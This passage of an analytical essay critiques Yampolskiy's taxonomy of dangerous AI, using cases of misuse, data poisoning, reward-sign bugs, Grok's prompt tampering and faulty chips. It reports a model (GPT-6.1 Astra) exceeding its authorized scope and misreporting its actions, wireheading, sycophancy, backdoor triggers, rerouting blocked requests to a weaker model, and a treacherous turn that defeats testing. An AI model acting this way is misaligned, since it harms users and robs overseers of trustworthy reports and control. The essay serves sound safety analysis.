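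One case involves both misuse and malicious design. According to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026), a Russian group used Claude to try to develop a fully autonomous swarm of kamikaze drones. The group didn't have to change Claude to do this, but the swarm itself would be a clear example of pathway a and the kind of weapon the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit.

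Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical misuse. Martin points out that the company gives no broader figures for how much misuse it detects. The cases therefore show that states, armed groups and criminals try to use AI for serious harm, but not how often they try or how much they gain.

Some evidence suggests that the gains are growing. According to CyberScoop's summary of Anthropic's findings, AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that the group had not yet seen state-backed hackers or propagandists achieve breakthrough capabilities. The May edition describes the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about) that the group believes criminals developed with AI. The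 criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google's discovery may have prevented this.

### Hijacking and poisoning

There is less evidence of outsiders corrupting a safe model. During 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed hackers and propagandists it tracks. In May 2026, the group described attackers who targeted AI software and the components it depends on, then tried to move into their victims' wider networks. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that attackers built to take over other people's exposed models and use them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. However, hijacking may change who gives a model orders without changing the model itself.

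*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* cites a data poisoning experiment in which Wan and colleagues added about 100 poisoned examples during instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The model then reliably produced propaganda of their choice when its input contained certain trigger phrases. In another demonstration, researchers uploaded PoisonGPT, an altered version of the open model GPT-J, to Hugging Face. It spread targeted disinformation and still passed standard safety checks. These demonstrations by researchers show that a saboteur would need little material and might escape notice, but not that any saboteur has succeeded.

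### The worst-case argument

Yampolskiy bases his claim that deliberate design is the gravest danger on one sentence in his conclusions, where he reasons that purposeful design "can include all other types of unsafe modules". With the missing step added (the second below), the argument is:

1. A person who designs an AI to do harm can include every unsafe feature that could arise by accident.
2. The worst AI that someone could design is therefore at least as harmful as the worst that could arise by accident.
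3. AI that is malevolent by design is therefore the most dangerous type.
4. It is also the type most difficult to defend against.

The second step follows from the first. Let D be all the systems that people could design to do harm and A all those that could arise by accident. If D contains everything in A, then

maximum harm in D ≥ maximum harm in A.

The sign allows a tie. If a design error and a malicious design could each kill everyone, their worst cases are equally bad, and the argument doesn't show that one is more dangerous than the other.

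The third step measures danger by the worst possible harm. People dividing a budget between dangers usually care about expected harm, which is an event's harm multiplied by its probability. The figures below are invented.

| Invented figures | Deliberate design | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a given year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 500 |

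In this example, the deliberate disaster is 20 times as deadly, but the accident has five times the expected deaths. Deliberate design would become the greater danger by this measure if its chance rose above 1 in 2,000. The argument doesn't establish whether the real chance is above or below that figure. Neither does the table, because it is meant to cover all paths to danger regardless of their likelihood or severity, as *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) notes.

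Later in 2016, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker changed the premise that purposeful design "can include" the other safety problems. They wrote that it is "just as likely to include" them, and Yampolskiy's slides repeat this version. The new claim is stronger because it is about probability, but they give no evidence for it. Even if it is true, it covers only how likely a malicious system is to have other faults once somebody has built it, and can't be used to estimate how many people will build one.

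The best defense of the third step comes from computer security, where engineers plan for the worst case because attackers will look for it. A lock that rarely fails by chance is still useless once burglars know a trick that opens it. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker apply this reasoning to AI, writing that a safety mechanism can't be considered functional if it isn't designed to resist malevolent people. This is a sensible standard for testing safeguards, but it doesn't show that deliberate harm deserves more attention than accidents, since a safeguard has to work against both.

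### What a designer can build

The first step is true only if malicious designers have the same means as the people who have accidents. Some of the accidents that worry Yampolskiy involve very advanced systems, such as a self-improving superintelligence that escapes its makers' control. Building a hostile superintelligence requires the ability to build a superintelligence at all, and the criminals in Google's account have trouble building even an ordinary model of their own. This objection is weaker for governments, which have more money and skill, and for thieves and saboteurs, who can start from somebody else's model.

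Designers also have to want the result. An army wants drones that spare its own soldiers, and extortionists want victims who can pay. An AI that killed everybody, including its makers, could arise by accident, but almost no attacker would want it. A few might, since Yampolskiy's slides include cults and psychopaths among those who could act, and *Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) adds depressed people seeking suicide by AI. But these people are probably among the least able to build a very advanced system.

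A better reply is that a person can include a flaw without understanding it. Someone could imitate a careless laboratory by skipping the tests and letting a system improve itself unsupervised, and could get any result that carelessness can produce. The first step therefore holds as a claim about what is possible. But the person would not control the outcome, and the chance of a disaster would be about the same as in a laboratory that was careless by accident.

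### What makes it hard to defend against

Yampolskiy gives no separate reason for the fourth step, but a good one is that attackers, unlike ordinary bugs, adapt to engineers' fixes. Basu gives an example from Anthropic's findings, in which researchers on a state-backed grant were trying to alter chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, so that it would spread more easily or evade immune defenses. Claude blocked their most sensitive requests, and the platform they were using sent those requests to a rival model with weaker safeguards.

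An AI preparing the treacherous turn of pathway h would adapt just as deliberately malevolent AI does, even if nobody intended it to. Human attackers are limited by their need for accounts, money and helpers, and some fear prison. A faulty product from a trusted company faces none of these obstacles, because its customers install it themselves.

Yampolskiy thought little could be done about pathways a and b once AI was widespread. He mentioned a proposal that an early superintelligence might become a benevolent singleton, a single power in charge of the world, and prevent anyone from developing malevolent AI. He considered this very likely to fail, because other AIs might come first or because even a singleton would have practical limits.

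### An answer to critics

Yampolskiy also uses the possibility of deliberately dangerous AI to answer critics of AI safety research. He summarizes two of them, Waser and Loosemore, as arguing that the supposed dangers are side effects of particular implementations and may never appear in real systems. He replies that this can't be true of AI that somebody designs to be dangerous, and that the criticism therefore can't make the research less important.

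AI designed to cause harm counts against the view that AI can't be dangerous. A drone designed to kill people is dangerous even if it has no unwanted side effects. Malicious designs can also fail when they are implemented, as the Yemeni rocket apparently did, but few people would rely on every attacker being incompetent.

However, the reply proves only that there is some danger to study. A critic could accept all of it and still believe that AI built with good intentions will never turn against its makers. Özkural, for example, holds roughly both views.

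Yampolskiy's reply also justifies research into protection against attackers, which is different from the research the critics doubted. In this passage he describes AI safety as a sub-field of cybersecurity. Much of AI safety research, however, looks for ways to make an AI's goals match its designers' intentions. Such research would not stop a terrorist whose AI already does exactly what the terrorist intends, and better methods might even help the terrorist.

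### Malevolent to whom?

Both arguments assume that people can agree on which AI is malevolent, but one of Yampolskiy's own examples makes this doubtful. He writes that the West may consider an AI malevolent if the Islamic State correctly designs it to enforce Sharia law, and that the Islamic State may think the same of an AI that the West correctly designs to enforce liberal democracy.

He puts this example under c, mistakes before deployment, although he describes the designers as making no mistake and the AI as working as they intended. It doesn't fit easily under a either, because each side believes its own system is good. The example is "on purpose" only in the sense that people deliberately built the system they wanted, not in the sense that they wanted it to do harm.

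Yet the same description fits many of the weapons under (a). An army's drone works as its designers intended, and they approve of it, though the people it targets don't. The difference may be that a drone exists to injure somebody, although an AI that enforces a law by force will also injure people who resist.

Yampolskiy added a sentence acknowledging that malevolent AI is hard to distinguish from a somewhat more effective weapon, but it does not resolve the problem. One possible test is whether the system does what its user wants, as a weapon does, or has hostile goals of its own. That test would remove most of the examples from pathway a, including nearly all the military ones.

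The cases from 2026 raise the same problem. Anthropic treats the Yemeni team's guidance software as misuse, but an engineer at a Western arms company who writes similar software is doing an ordinary job. Basu notes that the surveillance system in Mali could produce a dossier on any phone number without a warrant. A government and the people it watches might disagree about whether that is policing or repression.

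Danger depends less on moral views than malevolence does. People within range of a rocket are in danger whatever their moral code, and an engineer can calculate the range without deciding who is right. Someone classifying a rocket could therefore record whom it endangers and whether its designers meant to endanger them, and leave the moral judgment to others. This would not settle the Islamic State example, in which the two sides disagree about whether enforcing the rules is harmful.

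Yampolskiy thinks very little can be done to stop people creating malevolent AI until doing so is a crime, and a criminal law would have to define "malevolent AI". Governments would write that definition, and they own many of the weapons that the taxonomy places under pathway (a).

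## Danger created by mistake

Yampolskiy thinks design mistakes are probably the most talked-about source of problems with future AI. He puts them under pathways c (before deployment) and d (after deployment), and defines the column as "side effects of poor design". But his examples also include user errors and cases where the designers get exactly the system they wanted.

### Faults in the design

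The main worry under pathway c is what Yampolskiy calls the "wrong AI", which lacks properties its designers specified or behaves in ways they didn't want, such as seeking dominance. The cause could be a simple bug, a fitness function that gives one factor too much weight, or goals that conflict with human values.

An early experiment at OpenAI illustrates each of these on a small scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, a language model that continues a given text, to write continuations that people would like:

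1. People read an excerpt from a book and chose the best of four continuations.
2. From these choices, the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that gives any continuation a score r.
3. They then used reinforcement learning to make GPT-2 write continuations with a high value of R = r − β log(π/ρ).

Here ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 gives to a continuation, π is the probability that the newly trained version gives to it, and β is a weight. The second term penalizes moving away from the original model, which keeps the text natural. If β is too large, the model learns nothing. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a version without the penalty, using an automatic measure of cheerfulness as the score, the model wrote phrases like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

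Ziegler and colleagues found a mismatched goal in another part of the work, where they trained GPT-2 to summarize news articles. A model trained on 60,000 human ratings copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time, and raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 84% of cases. The researchers had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying. They suspect that some raters simply checked for copying, which is quick to do. The code was correct, but the ratings measured something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. Copying did little damage here, and even made the summaries more accurate. In 2025, users' thumbs-up ratings had a worse effect on GPT-4o, helping to make it sycophantic.

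The last design mistake under c is a system that resists correction. To avoid this, Yampolskiy wants systems to be "corrigible", meaning that they let people correct them, and to tend toward "domesticity", meaning limited ambitions. GPT-2 couldn't resist retraining, so its faults lasted only until somebody noticed them.

Some of Yampolskiy's cases involve no malfunction. He warns against basing an AI on an upload of an unvetted person's brain, because it would probably have ordinary human faults such as greed and envy, made worse by its greater power. The mistake here would be deciding to make the upload, even if it copied the brain perfectly.

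### Misheard commands and foolish orders

Yampolskiy includes misunderstood commands in pathway d. His example is the phrase "recognize speech using common sense", which sounds much like "wreck a nice beach you sing calm incense". He also imagines a machine that reads its user's thoughts to save effort and then carries out subconscious desires or nightmares. Two people might also give a system conflicting orders.

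A system can also understand an order perfectly and do harm by carrying it out. An AI built only to answer questions might try to seize more computing power to answer them better. An AI told to protect humanity might behave like an overly strict parent and leave people no free will. The order itself might also be foolish.

That last case doesn't fit the definition of the column very well. Suppose an office manager tells an AI agent to delete all the old customer files, and it deletes records that the firm has to keep by law. The manager was careless, and the agent worked as designed. The agent could have listed the files and asked for confirmation. But if leaving out such a safeguard counted as poor design, users would hardly ever be at fault, because designers could add some safeguard against almost any foolish order. The design still deserves attention, because a designer can add the confirmation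 step once for everybody, while a firm has to warn each new employee separately.

### A reversed sign

In the GPT-2 work, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while reorganizing their code, so training favored the continuations with the lowest scores. They had told the raters to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful, so GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem after it had finished.

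Reversing the reward would normally have produced gibberish, they explain, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The result was a model that looked for negative text while staying close to natural language. Their formula for the best possible policy shows why this combination is so bad. With the correct signs, the ideal model gives a continuation a probability proportional to

ρ × e^(r/β).

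With the reward reversed and the penalty still working, this becomes

ρ × e^(−r/β).

The researchers scaled the scores so that the original model's continuations had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If β = 1, correct training multiplies the weight of a continuation that scores −2 by e^(−2), or about 0.14. Reversed training multiplies it by e^2, or about 7.4, which makes the weight about 55 times as large as under correct training. Because ρ is still in the formula, text that the original GPT-2 would hardly ever write remains unlikely, which rules out most gibberish. A more accurate reward model would make the results worse, since it would be better at identifying what people dislike.

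Reversed labels in the training data can have the same effect. Raters' choices often end up the wrong way round, as Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, point out. They start from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(d). Here d is the difference between the two answers' scores, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If each label has a chance ε of being reversed, the chance that the data show a preference for A is

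(1 − ε)σ(d) + ε(1 − σ(d)).

At ε = 0 the data are correct, and at ε = 1/2 they contain no information about the preference. At ε = 1 the expression becomes 1 − σ(d), which equals σ(−d), the same result as a reward with the wrong sign. Swapping two columns in a spreadsheet can therefore do as much damage as typing a minus sign in the code. Xu and colleagues let ε vary between pairs of answers and propose a training method that accounts for this variation.

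Reversed labels in one subject can affect a model's preferences in others. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, either medicine or finance, with labels that favored the harmful answer. The reward models then also preferred harmful answers when the questions were general. The effect did not appear in a control experiment where both answers in each pair were sound medical advice and the label favored the more polite one. Language models trained on the same harmful pairs were much less affected. The researchers chose the harmful labels deliberately, but the same labels assigned by mistake would produce the same reward model.

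### One flaw, two causes

In Yampolskiy's own example of a reversed sign, a hacker makes the change in the system meant to cure cancer, so it belongs under b, while the bug at OpenAI belongs under c. The same technical check could catch either. Before training, a developer can score a few texts that everybody agrees are good or bad and check that the good ones get the higher reward. During training, people can read samples of the output. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories that would have let any rater stop the training when it went wrong.

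Sabotage requires different protection from honest mistakes. A colleague's review will often be enough to catch a slip, because the programmer wants it found, but a saboteur may alter the check itself or wait until it has run before reversing the sign. The developer therefore needs limits on who can change the code, a record of every change, and checks that no one person can edit. The cord also becomes a risk, because a malicious rater could use it to obstruct the work.

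The two examples also differ in timing. GPT-2's reward affected the model only during training, so a hacker who reversed the reward's sign after release would have changed nothing until the next round of training. Yampolskiy's hacker needs a system that keeps optimizing its fitness function while in use. A closer comparison is a saboteur who reversed the sign during OpenAI's training run, which would be pathway a. The resulting model would have been the same as the one the researchers found when they woke up. To tell pathway a from pathway c, an investigator would have to check the record of changes and ask the programmers what they had intended.

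### People who know the risk

Often developers did not want to cause harm but had some idea that it could happen. A developer may know of a danger and release the system anyway. The Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, distinguishes four states of mind. The table applies them to the company that sells software for suggesting doses of medicine.

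| State of mind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person wants the harm | An engineer mixes up the units so that patients will fall ill |
| Knowledge | The person doesn't want the harm but is practically certain of it | A manager knows that children will get overdoses and sells the software for the profit |
| Recklessness | The person consciously ignores a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A manager reads a tester's warning about odd doses and releases the software without looking into it |
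| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but isn't | Nobody checks the units, though any careful company would |

If no reasonable check would have found the fault, the company isn't even negligent.

The engineer clearly belongs under "on purpose" and the negligent company under "by mistake", but the two managers are harder to place. Yampolskiy describes the "on purpose" column as "deliberate actions". He must mean something narrower than deliberately releasing software, which both managers did, because every company that releases anything does so deliberately.

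Yampolskiy's examples of criminal software help classify the manager who is certain of the harm. People who write a program to cheat on taxes or trade on inside information want money and accept that others will lose by it. If their software belongs under pathway a, that category can't require a wish to hurt people. Jeremy Bentham called such harm "obliquely" intentional, because the person foresees it but doesn't want it as an end or a means. On that basis, the manager who knowingly sells dangerous software also belongs in the first column.

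Recklessness could be classed as either purpose or mistake. The Model Penal Code makes it sufficient for guilt when a law doesn't specify a state of mind, which groups the reckless with people who act on purpose. In ordinary speech, though, a driver who speeds and hits somebody has had an accident. The usual remedies, testing and background checks, would do little to stop a reckless manager who releases a system despite a known problem. A tester has already found the problem, and a background check would reveal nothing because the manager isn't a saboteur. It would help more if somebody with less to gain could stop the release, or if the penalty were large enough to make the risk unattractive. Turchin and David Denkenberger later put people who knowingly take risks in a separate category.

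For negligence, there is a well-known formula. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is negligent who fails to take a precaution when

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a check of the units costs $5,000, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error that would cause a loss of $10 million. Then P × L is $10,000, and a company that skips the check is negligent. What anybody at the company knew doesn't enter into the calculation. If a tester had warned the manager about the units, the figures could be the same, but ignoring the warning would be reckless.

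It can be hard to say what a company knew. A tester may notice a problem that the manager never hears about, so that no one person both knows of the risk and decides to take it. OpenAI's testers felt vaguely uneasy before the GPT-4o update, but this is weak evidence of recklessness, though one could argue that the company should have investigated.

### Grok's changed instructions

The line is also hard to draw in two 2025 episodes involving Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users' posts on his social network X. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. When someone asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary, it discussed violence against white farmers, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. These answers stopped within a few hours.

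xAI's explanation, which VentureBeat reproduces, was that somebody had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, its standing instructions, at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had got round the company's review process for such changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. xAI promised additional checks and began to publish Grok's prompts.

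If this account is right, the change was a deliberate act after deployment, which suggests pathway b. But we can't infer the person's purpose from the fact that the change was unauthorized. An employee might have wanted to spread propaganda, or might have thought that Grok's answers on South Africa were wrong and tried to correct them. Perhaps nobody expected the subject to come up in a conversation about baseball. The pathway depends on who made the change, what they wanted and what they foresaw. xAI gave the time of the change almost to the minute, but it didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes.

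xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025), so by May it had reason to know that its staff could alter the prompt without approval. Leaving that gap open looks like negligence, or recklessness if somebody had considered the risk and accepted it. The episode may therefore belong under b for the employee and d for the company.

### Grok's faulty update

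On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments, some of them praising Hitler. xAI again published an explanation, this time describing a mistake. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update late on 7 July had unexpectedly brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI said that the old code had made Grok susceptible to extremist views in the posts it was answering, and that the cause was unrelated to the underlying language model.

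If Grok counts as a single system that was already in use, this is a clear case of d. However, Musk seemed to disagree with his company. On 12 July, the day xAI apologized, he wrote in a post quoted by Maginative that he had spent several hours trying to solve Grok's problems through its prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the trained model on which the chatbot runs, so if he was right, at least part of the fault came from training and belongs under c. Musk had also said that Grok was too eager to please and too easy to manipulate, which puts some of the blame on users who provoked it.

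xAI had, moreover, recently changed Grok's instructions on purpose. It had told the chatbot to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported on the day of the posts.

| Fact that would decide the case | Cell |
|---|---|
| Engineers restored the old instructions by accident | d |
| Poor training data made the model prone to such posts | c |
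| xAI chose new instructions without foreseeing the result | d |
| xAI chose new instructions and was practically certain of the result | b |

Several of these explanations could be true together. Poor training data might have made the model prone to such posts, and the update might then have removed whatever had prevented them. There is no evidence that anybody at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler, and the company disabled the bot and apologized. The remaining dispute is over how much the accidental update contributed compared with xAI's deliberate decisions.

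### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, it confirmed that it was holding the model back. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope of its authorization and whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) says that Astra would go beyond its task without checking back for instructions.

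This is the clearest example of c among the recent cases. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, OpenAI wanted a more persistent model and got one, but had to weigh that persistence against unauthorized behavior. "Side effects of poor design" fits well here, though "poor" may be harsh for a fault that the developer found before release. Under the 2016 definition, an internal cause requires the system to modify itself, which none of these accounts mentions, although deception might suggest a system with plans of its own. The accounts differ on whether OpenAI delayed or canceled the release, but the case belongs in the same cell either way.

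The fault was partly foreseeable, because persistence had already caused trouble in OpenAI's earlier long-running model. The company had added new evaluations and closer monitoring before it restored limited access. Training another persistent model was still a known risk, but taking such a risk with precautions isn't necessarily reckless, and the tests caught the problem in Astra.

If OpenAI had released Astra in October without running the two evaluations, any resulting harm would probably have counted as a mistake, perhaps a negligent one. Once it had the results, releasing the same model without fixing it could have been reckless. OpenAI itself decided to scrap the model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A company with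 more to gain from a release, or less patience, might have judged the same results differently.

Developers have an incentive not to test, because they can't be blamed for ignoring a bad result they never got. Courts deal with a similar problem when defendants avoid finding out what they strongly suspect. The Model Penal Code generally treats people as knowing something if they are aware that it is highly probable. Written records make it harder to avoid knowing. OpenAI's proposed guidelines for safety cases in frontier training include a section on investigating misalignment incidents. If developers kept written records of this kind before each new round of training, an investigator could see which risks they knew about when they decided to continue.

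## Dangers from the surroundings and from the system itself

Pathways e to h cover AI that becomes dangerous without any obvious human malice or error. The cause is the environment in e and f, and the system itself in g and h. Both columns include a wider range of cases than their headings suggest.

### Minds that nobody designed

Under pathway e, Yampolskiy lists ways to get a complete AI without designing it. Astronomers might receive one in a signal from another civilization. A computer might find one by searching through possible minds. Someone might upload an animal's brain or work out how to run inactive ("junk") DNA as a program. In each case, people would have a working system whose goals they had not chosen.

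He suggests searching with a method devised by computer scientist Leonid Levin, which runs all possible programs side by side and gives the shorter ones more time. If a suitable program is L bits long and needs t steps to show what it can do, the search takes about 2^L × t steps. With L = 20, that is about a million times t. With L = 300, which is less than 40 characters of text, 2^L is about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody will find a mind this way unless minds are very short programs or something guides the search. Training a neural network is a guided search, but people choose the data and the score that guide it, so they bear some responsibility for what it finds.

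People play a part in the other cases too. Someone has to decode the alien signal and run the program it contains, and doing so without isolating the program is careless, which suggests pathway c. The senders might also have designed it to do harm, which would fit pathway a except that those responsible wouldn't be human. The animal upload resembles uploading an unvetted person, which Yampolskiy lists as a design mistake. Although nobody can vet a chimpanzee in the same way, people can decide not to upload it.

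Unlike pathway e, which concerns where a system came from, pathway f covers physical changes to an AI that already exists. Yampolskiy mentions cosmic rays and manufacturing defects, and compares the resulting changes to mutations in living things. A manufacturing defect isn't really part of the surroundings, since the factory put it inside the chip. The two pathways have little in common except that no person is clearly responsible, and the MIT coders later had trouble with the category.

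### Faulty chips

Yampolskiy's flipped bit was a thought experiment, but companies now measure hardware errors because training a large model takes thousands of chips, and a fault in one can spoil the whole run. A particular worry is silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong result without signaling an error. According to Meta (2025), engineers had reduced soft errors, the kind of bit flip that cosmic rays can cause, to about one fault per million devices. Silent data corruption, often due to defects in the silicon, now occurs at about one fault per thousand devices.

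Wear is a large part of the problem. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective graphics processors from the training clusters of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Tests before installation caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared about a year after the processor went into service. Error-correcting codes protected the memory, so the errors came from the circuits that do the calculations, which heavy use seems to have worn out. In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved model, and at least six showed sudden jumps in the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, while others ran normally.

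Confirmed hardware errors are still rare relative to the amount of computation. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google repeated about 0.25% of the training steps for these models because something looked suspicious, and that 6% of the repeats revealed real hardware errors. That works out to about one training step in 6,700, not counting errors that raised no suspicion.

The effect of an error depends partly on which bit it changes. In the common 32-bit format, a computer stores the number 0.5 as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Changing the last bit of the fraction alters the number by about 0.00000006. Changing the first bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38, which can ruin every later calculation that uses it. But the size of the first deviation does not reliably predict the final damage. *TrainSDC* (2026) explains that some errors fade as training continues, while others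 bias later updates and do lasting harm.

Much of this research relies on simulated faults, but Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, used 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests. They trained identical models on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. The models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, gradually diverged, but the loss stayed nearly the same. They then fine-tuned a language model (trained it further) to answer multiple-choice questions. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. On one task, though, the loss jumped near the end of training, leaving a model with an accuracy of zero, compared with about 91% for the healthy machine's model.

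Flipped bits can also affect a finished model. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 simulated trials on a small language model, in which about 3 in every 10,000 of the tested bits flipped at random. In 26 trials the model became very bad at predicting text, and in most of the others it stayed close to normal. A stray cosmic ray would flip far fewer bits, but the researchers also found that flipping certain single bits could do severe damage. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) links such errors to incoherent text, drifting meaning and sudden breakdowns.

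These errors all made the models less competent, but none gave a model hostile goals. A language model's good behavior depends on a great many weights, not a single bit for friendliness, so a random change is more likely to produce nonsense than a coherent plan to hurt people. Yampolskiy's example is more realistic for the ordinary software around a model, where one stored value may determine whether a user can open a file. Meta warns that corrupted results can bypass policies on privacy and integrity.

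Many of the measured errors happened during training, so their timing puts them in the upper row, although Yampolskiy's list for e contains only ready-made minds. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that an attacker can also cause bit flips deliberately and make a model much less accurate, which moves the case from f to b.

Someone may be responsible even for an accidental fault. Meta runs one set of tests across its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Once such testing is normal practice, a company that runs a medical model on chips it has never checked is arguably making a mistake, which moves the case to category d.

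### Competitors, institutions and markets

The environment column leaves out other companies, the institutions that use AI, and the market, which are probably the surroundings that affect AI developers most. Suppose two firms can each test a new model for three months or release it immediately. The profits below are invented.

| Firm's choice | Its profit if the rival tests | Its profit if the rival releases at once |
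|---|---|---|
| Test first | $10 million | $2 million |
| Release at once | $15 million | $6 million |

Each firm earns more by releasing at once, whatever its rival does, so both skip the tests and earn $6 million each. If both had tested, each would have earned $10 million. If one of the models harms somebody, the table records a design flaw under c but not the reason nobody found it. Neither firm wanted the harm or misjudged its own interests. A rule that made both firms test would do more good than telling the engineers to be more careful. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues later called this kind of competitive pressure "environmental".

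Institutions can make a system more dangerous without changing it. A hospital might dismiss the pharmacists who check its dosing software because the software is usually right. The software would contain the same errors, but more of them would reach patients. Yampolskiy counts the loss of jobs to machines as a mild danger, but he doesn't assign it to any of his eight lettered pathways, and none fits it well. The machines may work as their makers and buyers intended, and the harm comes from how employers use them.

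### What counts as self-modification

Many of Yampolskiy's examples under g and h don't meet his own definition of an internal cause, which requires the system to modify itself.

| Case | Does it fit the definition? |
|---|---|
| A seed AI rewrites itself and stops following its built-in rules | Yes |
| An AI removes its own friendliness as an irrational bias | Yes |
| An AI evolves an emotional module | Yes |
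| An AI seizes control of its own reward signal | Only if it changes itself to do so |
| An AI learns to swear from bad data | No, unless all learning counts |
| Several safe AIs become dangerous as a group | No |
| Parts of one AI fight over different sub-goals | No |
| An AI acts safely until it can take over | No |

Seizing the reward signal is known as wireheading. The word recalls experiments in the 1950s in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. Suppose a cleaning robot is built to maximize a reward signal between 0 and 1, which it receives every minute, and cleaning earns it 0.6 on average. If it can fix the signal at 1, it gains 0.4 a minute and has no further reason to clean. A robot whose goal is a clean room would leave the signal alone, because it would expect to stop cleaning after fixing it. The first robot could fix the signal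 by rewriting its own code or by covering the camera it uses to detect dirt, but only rewriting the code fits the definition.

Learning from bad data changes a system, but people wrote the procedure that makes the changes and often chose the data. If all learning counted as self-modification, nearly every fault of a trained model, including the sycophancy of GPT-4o, would have an internal cause, and the "by mistake" column would lose many of its best examples.

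A group of systems can become dangerous without any one of them changing. Two trading programs that sell when prices fall may each be harmless alone, but together they can turn a small fall into a crash. Each program is part of the other's surroundings, so this case would fit the taxonomy's environment column if that column covered markets.

The treacherous turn is a way of behaving, and the hidden goal behind it could have come from a saboteur, a design error or self-improvement. Its importance lies in what it does to testing. If a safe system and a treacherous one are both certain to pass a test, then

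P(treacherous given a pass) = P(treacherous),

and the tester has learned nothing. Knowing this doesn't help anyone decide how the system came to be treacherous.

### The regress objection

Even the cases that fit the definition face an objection, which traces the cause back to the people who built the system:

1. Every self-modifying system starts from a version that people built or obtained.
2. It changes itself only because that version had the ability and the tendency to do so.
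3. If its makers wanted the dangerous result, they acted on purpose. If they didn't, they made a mistake.
4. Every case under g and h therefore belongs in another column.

The third step doesn't always hold, because a result that nobody wanted isn't always due to poor design. Sometimes no reasonable check would have revealed the danger. The same argument would also trace sabotage back to the saboteur's parents and teachers, and a chip's fault back to its manufacturer. People stop tracing causes at some point, and the objection gives no reason to go further back for self-modifying systems than for anything else.

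A better place to stop tracing the cause is the point where people lost control. As long as engineers review each change and can undo it, a dangerous change that gets through is a failure of review and belongs under c or d. Once a system makes changes that nobody can check or reverse, the cause is internal. Similarly, in law, a later person's free choice can break the chain of causes, so a locksmith who teaches a seemingly honest pupil isn't to blame for the pupil's burglaries.

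One difficulty with this reply is that control can fade gradually. An engineer who has to approve 500 changes a day may have the power to reject any of them but no time to read them. Another is that giving up control may itself have been a mistake, in which case the objection applies to that decision. The reply is most convincing as practical advice about which of several true causes to record, because people can repair the design while they have control but need some way to contain the system from outside once they have lost it.

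### A coding agent that rewrites itself

The objection and the reply give different results for a real self-modifying system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, took the name from Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, an AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the newer system tests its changes instead. It starts with one coding agent, which uses a language model to edit software, and repeats four steps:

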